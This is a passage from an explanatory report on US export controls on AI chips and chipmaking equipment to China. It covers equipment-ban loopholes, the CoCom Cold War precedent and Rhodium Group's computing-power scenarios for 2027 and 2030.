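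A ban on equipment also encourages China to make its own, but it is further behind in equipment than in chips. CSIS found that Chinese machines were still used almost only for older types of chip. The ban could therefore hurt Huawei for years, then help it once Chinese machines are good enough. Controls on parts for those machines can delay that point, so it mattered that the early rules did not cover parts.

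The controls also had gaps. American equipment makers expanded production in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, partly to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. China kept getting the machines, and the United States lost some of the factory work. In 2021 the three largest American makers sold about 1.6 times as much equipment to China as the United States exported there, and by 2024 the ratio was 3.1.

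### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The Soviet Union responded much as China has. It built its own computer industry, partly by copying IBM's machines, and bought or smuggled what it could not make. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers.

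The Soviet case shows that a country can respond to an embargo with a large chip programme of its own and still remain years behind. But central planning caused much of the Soviet lag. Soviet factories had little competition and no large consumer electronics industry to sell to, whereas Chinese chipmakers compete fiercely and have the world's largest electronics industry as customers. China also has far more foreign-trained engineers. CoCom is therefore better evidence that embargoes leak and need every major supplier to cooperate than that China will stay behind.

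### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group compares two policies. In one, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress strictly enforce limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies, including what they rent:

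| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement of export controls widens the US lead in every scenario. It helps most if Chinese production grows slowly, because Chinese companies then have nowhere else to get computing power.

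But the comparison down each column assumes that the policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows, which the two sides dispute. If the critics are right, strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast and a deal keeps it slow. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement gains only a larger lead in the years before. If production would grow at the same speed under either policy, as Allen's account of Chinese policy suggests, strict enforcement leaves the United States well ahead in 2030 too. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the main American influence on how fast Chinese production grows.

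In Rhodium's view, recursive self-improvement (using AI to build the next generation of AI) determines whether the lead in 2027 or in 2030 matters more. If it soon gives the leading country a lasting advantage, the 2027 lead matters most. If its effects build up gradually, the lead in 2030 and later matters more, and so does any help the controls give Chinese chipmakers.

Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" is more likely than either policy, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Allen warned in 2024 that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including a more determined Chinese effort, with comparatively few of the benefits.
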